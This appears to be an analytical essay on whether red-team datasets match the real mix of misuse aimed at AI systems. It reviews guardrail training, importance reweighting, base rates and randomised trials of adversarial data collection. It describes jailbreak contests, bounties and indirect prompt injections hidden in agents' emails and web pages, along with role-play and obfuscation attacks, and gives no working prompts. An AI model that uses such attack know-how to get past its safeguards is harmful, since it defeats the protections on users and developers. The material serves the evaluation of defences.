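# How well red-team data represent real misuse of AI systems

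## Asking for attacks and watching for them

Misuse of an AI system means using it to get help or content that could cause harm and that its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or the text of a phishing campaign. Developers teach their systems to refuse such requests largely by example, and they get the examples in two ways. One is red-teaming, in which they pay people or prompt other AI models to attack the system so as to find its failures. Attacks collected this way are called elicited data. The other is to record what people send when nobody has asked them to attack anything, and the attacks found in those records are called observed data.

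Both methods approximate the real attack mix, which is the distribution of misuse attempts that a deployed system receives. No developer has a complete record of it. If the attacks a developer asks for differ from the attacks its users send, a defence that does well in testing can do badly in use. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

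### How a system learns from misuse

A developer can train a model on attacks paired with refusals, and can also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs for misuse. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count both among the ad hoc methods that current defences rely on, and note that the training covers attacks already known to succeed.

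The guardrail is the simpler case. It is a classifier trained on pieces of text labelled "misuse" or "harmless". The classifier scores each text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error between the score and the label. After many rounds, the average error over the whole training set is low. Common examples count most towards that average, so a type of attack that makes up 60% of the set affects the parameters much more than one that makes up 1%. If a type is missing from the set, the classifier will catch it only if it happens to resemble something that was included. After training, the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the guardrail blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users.

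Developers can use data from different sources to train a guardrail, set its threshold and test it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built a guardrail against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained its classifiers on synthetic conversations written to match a list of rules. For several versions, it set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It then paid people to try to break the guardrail, and in December 2025 it ran the final version in the background on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic thus used observed data to learn what harmless use looks like, while the training attacks came from a generator and the test attacks from paid attackers. The paper lists training data "more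 representative of production traffic" as one possible improvement.

### What shapes a red-team dataset

The people who write attacks for datasets are an unusual group, and a fraudster or an angry former partner would presumably attack a system differently. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computing. Nineteen studied only attacks that fit in a single message.

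Public contests draw a wider range of people, but a few of them still write many of the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages they read. The researchers found five attack templates that worked, almost unchanged, across several scenarios and models. For four of the five, one person had written every example.

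Payment also affects which attacks people submit. Anthropic's bounty for breaking its guardrail paid up to $35,000, depending on how many of eight set questions an attack could get answered. Partway through, the company raised the pay for universal jailbreaks and cut it for narrower ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. Someone who wants a single answer has no reason to spend thirty hours making a jailbreak universal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest whose $171,800 pool rewarded the total number of successful breaks, speed, and being first. Paying for each break makes it worthwhile to resubmit one good trick in many small variations.

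Attackers also adapt to the model they are trying to break. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus 4.5. A dataset gathered against a weak model may therefore contain few attacks that work on a strong one. A randomised trial found that writing with a live model in view also changes what people write in other ways.

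Real misusers choose their own payloads, the harmful requests that a jailbreak carries, while red-teamers are usually given theirs. Anthropic gave its attackers eight questions to work on. The agent contest fixed the harmful action in each of its 41 scenarios and showed attackers the whole conversation in which their text would appear. Academic teams often take payloads from older datasets. Ten of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did so, and thereby adopted someone else's idea of what counts as harmful. One interviewee found that BeaverTails, a popular source, listed more than 100 harmful actions, most of which were rewordings of one another.

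Finally, curators tend to discard failed attacks. The agent contest logged 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. From the successes, the organisers built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, keeping at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. This is a sensible way to get variety, but it hides how often each pairing was broken, because one that attackers broke hundreds of times gets no more places than one they broke nine times. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound under generous conditions, not as real-world attack frequencies. The format is still an important source of attacks for developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest had run again several times by August 2026.

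### What watching misses

Chat logs, production traffic and honeypots (decoy services that record attackers' behavior) avoid most of these distortions because nobody assigns the attackers a goal or pays them for each successful attack. Their most obvious gap is that they record only what people have already tried. When a developer gives a model a new ability, such as control of a web browser, there is no history of people misusing it.

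A log also contains attacks that nobody noticed. No company's staff can read millions of conversations, so analysts mostly look at what an existing detector has flagged. The attacks it missed stay in the log labeled as harmless, and a developer who trains on those labels teaches the next detector to let them through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a case at the security company Sangfor, whose guardrail was trained on about 200,000 records, mostly written by an in-house team to clients' requirements. Between April and June 2026, a second system monitored the live traffic behind the guardrail and found threats that had got past it. The six that the team chose to work on included role-play framing and requests for help with gambling, neither of which is unusual. The count doesn't include threats that both systems missed.

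People behave differently when they know they are being recorded. A careful attacker can avoid a logged service by downloading an open-weight model and running it in private, so logs probably over-represent careless or curious users. To protect privacy, developers may also have promised to delete conversations after a fixed period, or not to read those of business customers, and they have good reason not to publish what they do read. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

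Without a sample of real attacks to use, Kaur compared two standard attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the user queries. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble everyday use, as most people would expect. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how far they differ from real attacks.

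Observed data also arrive late. Someone has to spot an attack, label it and retrain the defence while the mix of attacks keeps changing.

### Reweighting one mix to match another

If the trouble with elicited data is only that the proportions are wrong, arithmetic can put them right. Write P(x) for the share of attacks of type x in the real attack mix, and Q(x) for its share in the elicited mix. The importance weight of the type is

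w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

A type that is eight times as common in reality as in the red-team set gets a weight of 8. Multiplying each red-team result by its weight and averaging produces the result that the real mix would have given, because Q(x) × w(x) = P(x). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the use of such weights to correct for distribution shift to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work in 2000.

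In an invented example, a detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches) differs across three types of attack: undisguised requests, requests wrapped in role-play, and requests in obfuscated text.

| Attack type | Recall | Share of red-team mix (Q) | Share of real mix (P) | Weight (P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Role-play | 90% | 30% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Obfuscated text | 98% | 60% | 2% | 0.03 |

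On the red-team mix, overall recall is 0.10 × 60 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.60 × 98 = 91.8%. On the real mix, it is 0.80 × 60 + 0.18 × 90 + 0.02 × 98 = 66.2%. The developer would therefore report that the detector misses about one attack in twelve, when the same detector misses about one in three in real use.

The same detector would also distort observed data. If analysts read only what it flags, they will see roughly 73% plain requests, 24% role-play and 3% obfuscated text, instead of the true 80%, 18% and 2%. Plain requests look rarer than they are because the detector catches them less often than the other kinds.

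Reweighting can correct the red-team figure in principle, but the developer has to know P, which was missing in the first place. The developer also has to assume that red-teamers' role-play attacks are about as easy to catch as everyone else's, since the weights change only how much each type counts. Large weights also make estimates less reliable, a problem that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes for small samples in general. Suppose the red team wrote 1,000 attacks, of which only 100 are plain requests, and those 100 account for 80% of the result after reweighting. If measured recall on them is 60%, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, which can move the overall figure by almost 8 points.

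The method fails when Q(x) = 0, because the weight would require division by zero and there is no result to weight. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states that importance weighting requires everything that occurs in the target distribution to be possible in the source. Suppose that a tenth of real misuse is of a fourth type that no red-teamer tried, such as requests spread over many conversations, and that the other three types keep their proportions. Real recall could then be between 59.5% and 69.5%, and more testing on the other three types would not narrow that range without examples of the fourth.

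Published benchmarks have this kind of gap in coverage. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one set of agent records, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. Only 7 of the 67 tools that agents could call in AgentDojo also occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the test records contained no tool that appeared in the training data. None of the detectors did better than chance, although one of the same designs was nearly perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks also differ in how their makers built the attacks and labelled the results, so unfamiliar tools alone cannot explain the failure.

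Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed an organiser of jailbreak contests who thought full coverage was impossible: "You can never say this is representative because it's kind of a moving target."

### Representative by count or by harm

So far every attack has counted equally, so a request for a rude poem has had the same weight as a request for help with a pathogen. Few developers would want that. In the example of the invented detector, an obfuscated attack that gets through might do 100 times as much harm as an attack of either other type, perhaps because only determined people bother to obfuscate. Out of 1,000 real attacks, the 800 plain requests and 180 role-play attempts would then do 980 units of harm if they all got through, and the 20 obfuscated ones would do 2,000. The detector stops 480 + 162 + 1,960 = 2,602 of these 2,980 units, so its harm-weighted recall on the real mix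 is 87.3%.

The harm-weighted figure is much closer to the red team's 91.8% than to the 66.2% that comes from counting attempts. Measured by harm, real misuse is about 27% plain, 6% role-play and 67% obfuscated, which is tolerably close to the red team's mix of 10% plain, 30% role-play and 60% obfuscated. A dataset can represent the harm a developer faces fairly well even when it represents what people send badly, so anyone who calls red-team data "representative" has to say whether they mean of harm or of attempts.

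Weighting by harm depends on how much more harmful obfuscated attacks are than the rest, which nobody has measured. If they are only 10 times as harmful, the figure drops from 87.3% to 71.0%. Developers who concentrate on the worst attacks are making a judgement about severity that is often reasonable but that they cannot confirm from their data. Rando and colleagues make a related distinction between average-case and worst-case security. They think the field may be improving on the average case but has barely improved on the worst.

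### When misuse is rare

The real attack mix describes only misuse, and harmless use is far more common. The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of all inputs that are misuse. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless inputs, about 99% of its flags are correct. If misuse is instead 1 input in 1,000, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector flags 900, and 999,000 harmless inputs, of which it flags 9,990. Only about 8% of its flags are then correct.

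The general formula, with π for the base rate, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate),

where precision is the share of flags that are correct. Test sets rarely come anywhere near realistic values of π. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector of their own looked respectable on a standard measure: given a random attack and a random harmless session, it scored the attack higher 88% of the time. At a base rate of 2% it raised about twelve false alerts for each true one. The make-up of the harmless traffic mattered as well. Changing the share of innocent sessions that merely look suspicious moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

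Low precision is sometimes acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. But a guardrail that refuses requests outright needs a very low false positive rate. For half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector above would need to cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.09% without losing any recall. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at low false positive rates, such as 0.1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting detection at such rates separately for each family of attack, with the threshold set on realistic user traffic.

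Rarity also limits what developers can learn by watching for attacks. If an event happens at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r) to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so a developer needs about 3/r samples for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the invented example, obfuscated attacks make up 2% of misuse and misuse makes up 1 input in 1,000, so 1 input in 50,000 is an obfuscated attack. A developer would have to look through about 150,000 inputs for a 95% chance of coming across one, and would then have to recognise it, whereas a red team can write one in an afternoon.

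The same rule, applied in reverse, limits what a test with no harmful answers can show. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, Kaur calculates, its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000 independent prompts. Rewordings of one template are not independent. In sets built from families of 25 similar prompts, even a modest correlation within each family (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical results) means that 100 prompts provide only as much information as 29 independent ones.

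The ceiling also applies only to the distribution that the test prompts were drawn from. Kaur shows that a clean result on that distribution places no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two, because the failures may all come from kinds of prompts that the test rarely includes and real users send constantly.

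## A randomised trial of data written to fool a model

Red-teamers differ from real misusers in several ways at once, including who they are, what earns them money and which model they attack, so comparing a red-team dataset with a chat log cannot show which difference matters. An experiment can isolate one difference by assigning writers at random. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. It concerns question answering, not misuse, and its language models, such as BERT and ELECTRA, are far weaker than current ones. As in red-teaming, though, some writers could see a model's answers and earned money when the model was wrong.

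### Trying to fool a model, and succeeding

The trial recruited 984 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 741 of them wrote questions. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. All writers worked from the same pool of passages and received the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Writers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it with all five questions doubled their pay.

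Red-teaming usually mixes two effects that this design can separate. People who are trying to fool a model write different things from people who are not. Organisers then often keep only the attempts that worked, which changes the data again. To tell these effects apart, Kaushik and colleagues took the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each:

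- ordinary questions, from the group that saw no model;
- a random sample of what the BERT group wrote, whether or not it fooled BERT;
- only the questions that did fool BERT.

All three sets had the same number of questions on each passage. The difference between the ordinary questions and the random sample is the effect of trying to fool the model, and that between the random sample and the successful questions is the effect of selecting only questions that succeeded.

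The researchers trained BERT on each set and measured how often its answer exactly matched the writer's. The scores below are percentages, averaged over ten training runs, and the last column is the mean of their published scores for 12 outside datasets.

| BERT trained on | Ordinary questions | All attempts to fool BERT (random sample) | Successful attempts only | 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
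| Ordinary questions | 68.6 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| Random sample of attempts | 62.4 | 57.0 | 37.7 | 30.2 |
| Successful attempts only | 47.5 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 23.4 |

Trying to fool BERT made the data somewhat worse training data for ordinary questions (the score fell from 68.6 to 62.4) and somewhat better for questions that had fooled BERT (33.6 to 37.7). Discarding the failed attempts lowered the score on ordinary questions by another 15 points. It didn't help on the questions that had fooled BERT either, where the score went from 37.7 to 34.4, but results varied by several points from run to run, so that drop may not mean that discarding the attempts hurt.

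These figures probably understate the harm from selection, because the random sample also contained many questions that fooled BERT. The average passage supplied 3.3 of its five questions to the training set, so such questions must have made up roughly two-thirds of the random sample, or more.

The damage was smaller for RoBERTa, a stronger model that the researchers trained on the same three sets. Its scores on ordinary questions were 74.4, 72.5 and 67.9, in the order of the table. On questions that had fooled BERT, it scored 42.9, 48.0 and 49.2, so selecting attempts raised its score by about a point compared with using a random sample of them.

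Writers seem to have changed the subject of their questions as they learned what BERT could do. In held-out sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary group's questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of the BERT group's questions and 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, which gave writers a reason to ask about something else. Importance weights could correct the shortage by counting each of the 50 "when" questions about three times, but BERT got all 50 wrong, so they would still be unlike most questions about dates.

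Questions written to fool BERT were only slightly harder for it than ordinary ones. The version of BERT that the writers faced gave the exact answer to 29.6% of the random adversarial sample and to 32.5% of the ordinary questions on the same passages. Many of the failures that earned a bonus would presumably have happened with ordinary questions too. A long list of successful red-team attacks can likewise be due more to a weak model than to skilled attackers.

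### Where adversarial data helped and where it did not

Adversarial training data helped most on other adversarial tests. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had already collected three sets of questions that fooled RoBERTa, BERT and an older model, BiDAF, respectively. When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled BERT, it scored 21.9, 30.2 and 46.3 on these sets, compared with 12.8, 20.0 and 40.0 after training on ordinary questions. But ELECTRA gained nothing on these sets from training on questions that people had written to fool it.

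The 12 outside datasets came from a 2019 competition and included questions about biomedicine, news and school textbooks. On nine of them, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on six the gap exceeded 10 points. The means in the table suggest that selection accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in score. RoBERTa's means were closer together, at 43.9, 42.6 and 38.0, but were in the same order.

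One exception was DROP, a dataset of questions that often need arithmetic or comparison. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on ordinary questions and 38.1 after training on the random sample of attempts to fool BERT. DROP's question writers had also been asked to beat a model. Performance seems to depend on whether the people who wrote the test had the same aim as those who wrote the training data.

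Developers rarely train on red-team data alone, so Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 ordinary examples on which they had first trained the target models. BERT then scored about 72 on held-out questions from that original collection, whichever set they added. The gap remained on the trial's own ordinary questions, where BERT scored 69.0, 62.6 and 52.6. The extra ordinary data protected performance on questions from the same source, but helped much less on ordinary questions from elsewhere. A developer who mixes harmless traffic into a guardrail's training set should perhaps expect the same, and choose traffic from the product the guardrail will protect.

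A later trial had a different result on outside data. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) also used random assignment of writers, with 2,000 questions collected by each method. On outside datasets from the same competition, ELECTRA scored 58.8 after training on the adversarial questions and 52.0 after training on the ordinary ones, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. It lost less than a point on SQuAD, a standard test of ordinary questions. The target model was much harder to fool, and fewer than 2% of the adversarial questions were both valid and successful. The researchers kept the rest as well, so the adversarial set shows the effect of writers trying to fool a model, with almost no selection for questions that succeeded.

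The two trials do not settle whether trying to fool a model makes data better or worse for other purposes. The later trial provides no evidence about the larger effect in Kaushik's table, the harm from keeping only the examples that fooled the model.

### Twenty rounds and a moving target

Kaushik's writers tried to fool a fixed model in a single round, but a developer can retrain a model on the attacks that fooled it and then invite people to attack it again. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that adversarial data needed many such rounds to be useful, and they ran 20.

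The task was to judge whether a sentence definitely follows from a paragraph. The researchers used only ten paragraphs to keep the cost down. One group of writers saw no model, another tried to fool a fixed copy of RoBERTa, and a third tried to fool a copy that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round, or 11,000 in all, and about 7,000 of those passed a label check. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model, but the researchers also kept the sentences that didn't fool it.

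The researchers and five other specialists wrote the test, about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without interacting with a model. Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. Its accuracy then levelled off, while accuracy from adversarial data kept rising. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written to fool the updated target reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. The model trained on data written to fool the fixed target fell in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2% on the test.

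The updated target probably did better because tricks that had worked on it stopped working after updates. The share of sentences that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level, so writers didn't need to change their approach. With the updated model, the share fell over time and the sentences grew grammatically more complex. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, could guess the right label 75% of the time for ordinary sentences, compared with 70% for sentences from the updated target.

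The data were also useful for training a model that none of the writers had tried to fool. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each complete set. It reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed target and 85.8% with data from the updated one. The advantage was smaller than for RoBERTa, which suggests that some of it depended on the model the writers were trying to fool.

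Wallace's result qualifies Kaushik's but does not overturn it. On two outside datasets, models trained on the three kinds of data did about equally well, so even 20 rounds gave no advantage outside the ten paragraphs. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. By the end, each paragraph had around 700 training sentences, and no developer could cover every subject of possible misuse that thoroughly. A red team may therefore spend most of its time in the early stage, where ordinary data did better.

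### Stronger targets and stranger questions

Updating the target model improves the data over many rounds, but a stronger target also leads writers further from what people normally ask. Bartolo and colleagues showed this in *Beat the AI*. For each of three target models, they collected 10,000 training questions, accepting only those that beat the model. They then trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on ordinary SQuAD questions, again giving partial credit for overlapping words.

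| RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 82.8 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF (weakest target) | 80.0 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa (strongest target) | 72.1 |

The researchers interpret this as a gradual shift in the questions themselves. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of a sample of ordinary questions, compared with 8% of questions that had beaten BiDAF. They also suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may be poor at learning from data that people designed to beat them, and that a better model would learn more from it. The loss disappeared when they added the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions.

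When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, the new copy gave exact answers to 19.7% of a held-out set of questions that had all fooled the original. About one failure in five therefore came from the particular training run and had little to do with the kind of question. A red team that attacks one version of a model will also collect some failures of this kind, which the next version may not share.

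Questions written against a weak model were still good training for a strong one. On questions that had beaten RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on ordinary questions, 39.9 after training on questions that had beaten BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions that had beaten RoBERTa itself. This is compatible with the agent contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, in which attacks that had beaten a weak model never worked on the most robust one, because an attack can be worth including in a model's training data even if it no longer works on that model. A developer who deletes old attacks because the current model resists them may therefore lose useful training data.

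### How far this carries over to misuse

One objection to applying these results to misuse is that models trained on Kaushik's adversarial data did badly on questions from people who weren't trying to fool a model, whereas someone who attacks a guardrail is trying to get past it. If a defence only meets adversarial inputs, its poor performance on ordinary ones doesn't matter.

The objection is right about requests from people trying to beat a classifier. But a guardrail also receives harmless requests, which are the great majority, and requests from misusers who simply ask for what they want. The trial's ordinary questions are a better comparison for both of these, and adversarial data did worst on those questions.

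Even when people do try to fool a deployed system, most of their attempts may fail, and the system receives the failures along with the successes. The table's column for all attempts to fool BERT comes closest to this situation. Training only on successes gave a score of 44.0 there, 13 points below either alternative, even though every question in that test was written by someone paid to fool the model.

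A developer can reasonably count only successful attacks when weighting results, since failed ones do no harm, but this doesn't justify discarding the failures. Kaushik and colleagues trained three models on data from each of their two targets. On questions that had fooled the target, training on successes alone did between 3.3 points worse and 3.0 points better than training on a random sample of attempts. The developer would lose a lot elsewhere for no reliable gain.

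These numbers could be different for misuse detection, because a guardrail only has to choose between blocking and allowing, while every question has its own answer. Detecting offensive language is a closer case, and Dinan, Humeau and colleagues made a similar comparison for it in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), two years before Kaushik. They asked some crowdworkers to write offensive messages, and others to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They collected 3,000 of each, in three rounds, and retrained the classifier between the adversarial rounds. They kept only the adversarial messages that the classifier marked as safe, so their results combine the effect of trying to fool it with the effect of selecting the messages that did.

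The messages differed in much the same way as the questions had. About 18% of the ordinary ones contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, because the classifier already caught swear words. In a hand-labelled sample, bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages but 28% of the adversarial ones, while the share aimed at protected groups, such as religious or ethnic minorities, rose from 16% to 25%. A developer who counted types of abuse in the adversarial set would get a poor idea of what people write when they aren't trying to get past a classifier.

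Dinan and colleagues then trained one classifier on each set and scored both on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines recall and precision. On adversarial messages, the classifier trained on the adversarial set scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8. On ordinary messages, they scored 83.7 and 88.0 respectively.

The researchers also tested both classifiers on observed data, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Both classifiers had also trained on other comments from the same source. Adversarial training raised recall on the offensive comments from 82.0% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 82.2% to 71.4%, which means nearly twice as many false alarms. Where misuse is rare, doubling the false alarms roughly halves the share of flags that are correct. Thresholds may explain part of the drop in precision, because the researchers tuned each classifier on its own kind of message, and a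 stricter threshold might recover some of it.

Some newer methods are meant to prevent such false alarms during data collection. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for AI agents over several rounds, using language models to write the kinds of violations that the monitor missed or its data lacked. They paired each violation with a harmless version that differed in one detail, such as a permission or the recipient of a message, so that the monitor had to learn that detail and could not treat the whole situation as suspicious.

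No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kaushik's comparison on safety data by randomly assigning people to write attacks with or without a model in view, then training a defence on each set. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came nearest, with an experiment that changed only the instructions. A language model played the attacker under 45 sets of instructions and produced 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. The templates that included examples or definitions also differed from the rest in other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused these differences. Feffer and colleagues also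 trained no defence, so the experiment does not show whether the instructions would change what a defence learns.

*CHASE* (2026) used the same method to train a defence on attacks from each of two sources. Attack success fell by an average of 43.2% with one source and 28.6% with the other, but models wrote the attacks in both cases. The same experiment with attacks written by people would not be expensive by the standards of AI developers. Kaushik's trial took seven months and cost about $50,000.

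## What people write when asked to attack a model

The writers in those trials tried to make a model answer wrongly, whereas red-teamers try to make it produce something harmful. The best-documented early record of what red-teamers write comes from the AI developer Anthropic's paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The paper released 38,961 attacks by paid crowdworkers, nearly eight times as many conversations as a similar earlier set. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues still list the collection among four widely used red-team datasets.

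### Anthropic's crowdworkers

All 324 workers lived in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, where it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site, where it paid $20 an hour. It asked them to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It let them choose their own topics but told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded.

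Ganguli and colleagues paid workers the same whether or not an attack worked, unlike most bounties and contests. The scheme still rewarded repetition, because Mechanical Turk workers who finished conversations faster earned more per hour. Some workers used a template, asking for insults about one group after another and changing little except the group's name. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low-quality data.

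A small group of about 50 workers also wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The researchers estimated how good each worker was at drawing out harmful replies and found that some were clearly better than others. The main comparisons between models held up after the researchers adjusted for these differences. But no such adjustment can show what the dataset would have contained if 50 other people had written most of the attacks.

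Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks by the kind of harm the workers had sought, giving each attack up to two of 20 tags. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating) and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were much rarer. The instructions may explain much of this ranking. Anthropic had asked the workers to make an assistant say offensive things, and many tried to do so, whereas someone who wants help with a fraud doesn't care whether the assistant is offensive.

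Ganguli and colleagues compared their workers with the US population and found that about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share. This comparison is of little help in judging how well the data represent misuse, because nobody knows the demographics of people who misuse AI systems. The gaps they found in the attacks themselves are more informative. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff had also found in informal testing that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the published dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts contains no attacks of this type, and reweighting it could not fill that gap.

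### Two contests and two million conversations

Public events often give attackers narrower tasks. In 2023, DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a red-team challenge open to anyone who attended. According to the organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, participants held 17,469 conversations with leading models in two and a half days, working on 21 set challenges. The broadcaster KQED reported that a game board listed the challenges and the points for each, such as 20 for eliciting false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for eliciting bias against a particular group. The number of attacks of each type in the data therefore depends partly on what the organisers put on the board.

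The next year's event focused instead on major flaws in a single model, and the organisers were less interested in one-off jailbreaks, according to a winner's blog post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants had to find failures not mentioned in the model card, a published description of how the model is supposed to behave.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares data from both events with public chat logs. The researchers assembled 2,224,629 conversations, about 2 million of them from two logs of ordinary chatbot use, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Another 6,399 came from the 2023 event, little more than a third of the organisers' total, and 72,050 came from the 2024 event. The researchers then drew a sample of 103,981, taking up to 10,000 conversations of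 each type from each source.

They wanted to know whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversations. No single number captures complexity, so they used a dozen measures of the users' messages, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, how much a compression program could shrink the text (repetitive text shrinks more), and how well a small language model could predict the next word.

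To compare two groups on a measure, they used Cliff's delta,

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

where X is the value for a random member of one group and Y the value for a random member of the other. If neither group tends to have higher values, δ is 0, and if every value in the first group is higher, it is 1. Creo and colleagues treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. With so many messages, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference is what matters.

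The differences were small. The researchers sorted conversations into normal ones, failed jailbreaks and successful jailbreaks, and compared each pair of groups on each measure. The mean delta over these 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three comparisons fell outside the negligible range. The largest delta, 0.20, was for length, so a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. When they compared the six datasets with one another, 94% of the differences were small or negligible, and the mean delta was zero.

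Those means understate the differences between the groups because positive and negative deltas cancel out. For example, successful jailbreaks had longer messages than normal conversations but a less varied vocabulary, and averaging the two deltas hides both differences. The standard deviation is a better guide to the size of a typical difference. It was 0.085 for the three types of conversation, which is still negligible, and 0.17 for the datasets, which is just large enough to count as small.

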